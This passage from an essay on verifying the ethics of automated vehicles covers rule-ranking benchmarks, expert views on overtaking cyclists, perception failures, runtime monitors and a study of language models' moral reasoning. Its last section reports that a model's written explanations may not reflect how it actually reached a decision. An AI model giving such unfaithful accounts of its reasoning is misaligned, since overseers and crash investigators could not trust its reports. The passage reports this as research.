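These percentages include runs in which the car only drifted from the centre of its lane. The search also favours runs that go wrong, so the percentages are not estimates of how often a car would break a rule in normal traffic. The published results do not show how often the planners broke each rule, only that the learned planner broke every rule at least once and that the rule-based planner broke all but one in both the vehicle-only scenarios and those with pedestrians or cyclists.

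The severity score is more informative because it reflects the rules' priority. A rule's weight is 2<sup>m</sup>, where m is the number of rules that rank below it. With four rules in strict order, the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1, so breaking the top rule counts for more than breaking the other three together. However, the score records only whether the car broke a rule, so a light touch and a fatal impact add the same amount. The benchmark measures the extent of each breach separately, using kinetic energy for collisions.

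Simply counting broken rules would be misleading, as one scenario shows. The car drives straight across a junction while an oncoming vehicle turns left. In one run, the car fails to give way and collides, breaking the rules on collisions, clearance and time to collision. In another, the car swerves and avoids the crash, but it breaks the rules against leaving the drivable area, its own side of the road and its lane. Each run breaks three rules, but the crash is worse according to the ranking.

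### Comparing rankings with human judgement

A planner could pass all of these tests even if the rules were badly ranked. To check whether its ranking is reasonable, *ScenicRules* compares it with human preferences in the Reasonable Crowd dataset, which Bassam Helou and colleagues published in 2021. The dataset contains 92 scenarios, each with several possible trajectories. People looked at pairs of trajectories and said which they preferred, and *ScenicRules* counts how often its ranking favours the same one. The comparison leaves out progress and comfort because the dataset did not support those rules.

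| Method | Agreement with people's preferences |
|---|---|
| Rulebook and decision tree from 2021 | 78.4% |
| Logistic regression, trained on the preferences | 79.1% |
| Default *ScenicRules* ranking | 80.9% |
| Same ranking with adjusted thresholds | 81.8% |
| Random forest, trained on the preferences | 82.3% |
| Best ranking for each scenario | 86.0% |

The first five results are too close to show that any of these methods is clearly better. The designers of the default ranking had not fitted it to the preferences, but it did about as well as statistical models that had learned from them. A typical participant agreed with the majority only about 84 per cent of the time, so no single ranking could be expected to match everyone.

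To get the last result, a program kept the safety-critical rules at the top of the ranking and swapped the other groups until agreement stopped rising. It chose the order for each scenario from the same preferences used to measure agreement. The 86 per cent is therefore what a designer could achieve with hindsight, and agreement would probably be lower in a new scenario.

The cases in which the order changed may be more useful to a designer than the percentage. In one, several pedestrians walk close to the car. The default ranking favours changing lanes to give them more room, but most people wanted the car to stay on course because the pedestrians had caused the lack of space. The researchers suggest separating the car's own breaches from those caused by others, much as Censi and colleagues did with collisions.

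Two rulebooks can also match people's preferences about equally well but give different explanations of what was wrong with a manoeuvre. When the researchers altered how the software decides whether another vehicle is in front or to the side, overall agreement with those preferences rose only from 81.0 to 81.6 per cent, but a different rule determined which trajectory was better in 251 comparisons.

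Some researchers have proposed using expert judgement as the standard instead. Dyoub and Lisi describe an "ethical Turing test", which a machine passes if enough of its choices in dilemmas match those of an ethicist. The result can depend on the ethicist, since a maximising consequentialist and a strict deontologist would pass different cars in the invented collision.

### What experts say about an everyday conflict

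For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), Suryana, Calvert and colleagues asked 18 specialists about a much more ordinary conflict. Twelve worked at universities and six in industry, mostly in the Netherlands, the United States and Britain. Their fields included motion planning, safety, psychology, ethics and law.

Suryana and colleagues began the interviews with open questions about what a car should take into account when planning a manoeuvre, and sorted the answers into 13 types of reason, including safety, obeying the law, fairness, efficiency, comfort, local customs and the environment. After these questions, they showed a video of an automated car behind a cyclist riding at half the car's speed. The car may not legally cross the solid double yellow line, and no safe place to pass is in sight, but the oncoming lane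 is empty for the moment. The passenger has an important meeting.

Only one specialist said the car should stay behind the cyclist, and that person was also the only one who worked on automated vehicle law. At least six thought it should overtake. They argued that following would frustrate the passenger and other drivers, make the cyclist uncomfortable and perhaps create new dangers. Several others predicted that a human would take over the driving and pass the cyclist.

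Suryana and colleagues draw three guidelines from the interviews. Safety always comes first. The car should obey the law by default. It may depart from the law in limited ways if obeying it would defeat more important values and the departure is fully safe.

This resembles what most respondents told the Law Commission about mounting the kerb, but it is weak evidence for a rule about cyclists. The researchers asked what the car *would* do, so the views about what it *should* do came only from those who volunteered them. They also found many participants through their own professional networks. And "safety first" does not settle the case, because some specialists thought that crossing the line was dangerous and others thought that a long queue behind a bicycle was.

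The default *ScenicRules* ranking leads to the opposite decision. Crossing the line puts the car on the wrong side of the road, which breaks a rule in the second group, while following at a safe distance reduces only progress and comfort, which are in the last two groups. The car would therefore stay behind the bicycle. This ranking matches the public in four comparisons out of five, yet it disagrees with most of the specialists who gave an opinion on one of the most common conflicts in traffic. The designer has to decide whose judgment to trust, and another survey would only add one more opinion to weigh. If a rule departs from the view of the public or the specialists, the designer has a reason to look for errors, but agreement does not prove that the rule is right.

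### From the rule to the road

Even with a correct rule and a correct proof, a car can cause harm, because it applies the rule to what its sensors detect. Suppose the sensors in the invented collision miss the bystander, so the software treats the pavement as empty. Based on that data, swerving has the lowest total risk and redirects harm to no one, so consequentialism and deontology both permit it. The car may then hit the bystander while following the shared rule exactly.

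A model checker would find no fault with a car that hit someone on the pavement because it did not believe anyone was there, since the car chose the best plan given its beliefs. The proof shows only that the car does not swerve onto the pavement if it believes someone is there. The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a woman in San Francisco also failed because its beliefs about the situation were wrong.

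*Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) surveys attempts to make perception more reliable. A small change to an image can lead a neural network to mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. One group added logical rules about the shapes and colours of signs to the network's training. On a German collection of traffic signs, the resulting network withstood deliberate attacks much better than ordinary networks.

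Other researchers try to prove that small changes in the image cannot alter the final decision. Exact proofs quickly become too slow as networks grow, so researchers calculate safe bounds on the network's output instead. This method can fail to approve a reliable system. A successful proof covers only small changes to a given image, not cases where the camera failed to capture a person.

The physical machine can also behave differently from the model. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of specialists who consider the assurance of autonomous systems an unsolved problem. In one case, a robotic arm for capturing space debris appeared to meet some of its requirements in simulation, but tests on real hardware revealed limits that the simulation had missed. Monitors running alongside the arm detected faults that the researchers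 had introduced on purpose. For a car, this is an argument for combining methods: a proof for the decision rules, simulation and track tests for the whole vehicle, and a monitor that runs while the car is on the road.

### Systems that learn from data

Model checking suits programs that consist of explicit rules. A driving system that has learned from data consists largely of numerical weights, and none of them corresponds to a rule such as "do not redirect harm". Farrell and colleagues describe the choice between the two as a compromise, because rule-based systems are usually easier to understand and verify, while learned systems cope better with large and complex tasks.

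Engineers can build the rules into the training. Manas and colleagues describe networks that are penalized whenever their output contradicts a logical rule, and Li and Okhrin trained a car to keep an ethical cost below a limit. Both methods make breaches less common, but neither guarantees that the system will obey the rule in a scene unlike those it trained on.

A firmer method is to place a separate component between the learned system and the controls. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends leaving high-level decisions to a rule-based program that engineers can verify. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes a "governor" that simulates the likely results of each option and removes the less ethical ones. The enforcer for SLEEC rules could also supervise a system that learns, because it works separately from the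 system's decision-making.

How reliably such a component can enforce a rule depends on what the rule refers to. It can compare the car's speed with the limit, or its position with a lane boundary, without information about how the learned system reached its decision. But to enforce a ban on redirecting harm, it needs much of the perception and prediction that make the learned system hard to verify.

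A language model might seem to make it easier to check whether a car follows the rules, because it can produce written explanations for its decisions. Manas and colleagues describe an experimental planner that retrieves the traffic laws for a situation and uses a language model to interpret them. When the car approaches a school bus with flashing lights, the model produces a recommendation to stop and an explanation.

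Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, give reason to be cautious about such explanations. They gave a range of language models 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one of two people or groups. Some prompts asked the model to reason before it decided, and others asked it to decide first and explain afterwards. Another model then sorted the reasons into 16 types. The researchers counted saving the most lives, for example, as consequentialist and treating everyone equally as deontological.

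On average, about 53 per cent of the models' reasons were consequentialist when they reasoned before deciding, compared with about 62 per cent when they explained a decision already made. Samway and colleagues conclude that reasoning before a decision tends to favour deontology. The averages show the shift between the two conditions more clearly than a preference for deontology, because the reasons given before a decision were almost evenly balanced.

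Reasoning first also changed the models' decisions. When the groups differed in size, the models scored 0.79 for saving the larger one if they reasoned first and 0.64 if they decided first, on a scale where 1 means always saving the larger group. This was unexpected, because the models gave more deontological reasons when they reasoned first. The labels may partly explain the result, since models that appealed to the equal value of every life, which counted as a deontological reason, also tended to save the larger group.

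The two conditions involve separate decisions, so the experiment does not show whether a model misreports a choice it has already explained. But the reasons models gave before deciding predicted their decisions better than the reasons they gave afterwards. Samway and colleagues warn that even the earlier reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

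An explanation that a language model writes after a crash is therefore poor evidence of which rule the car followed. Investigators can get much better evidence from a log of what the sensors detected and which constraints the planner relaxed, like the one Torc's planner keeps.
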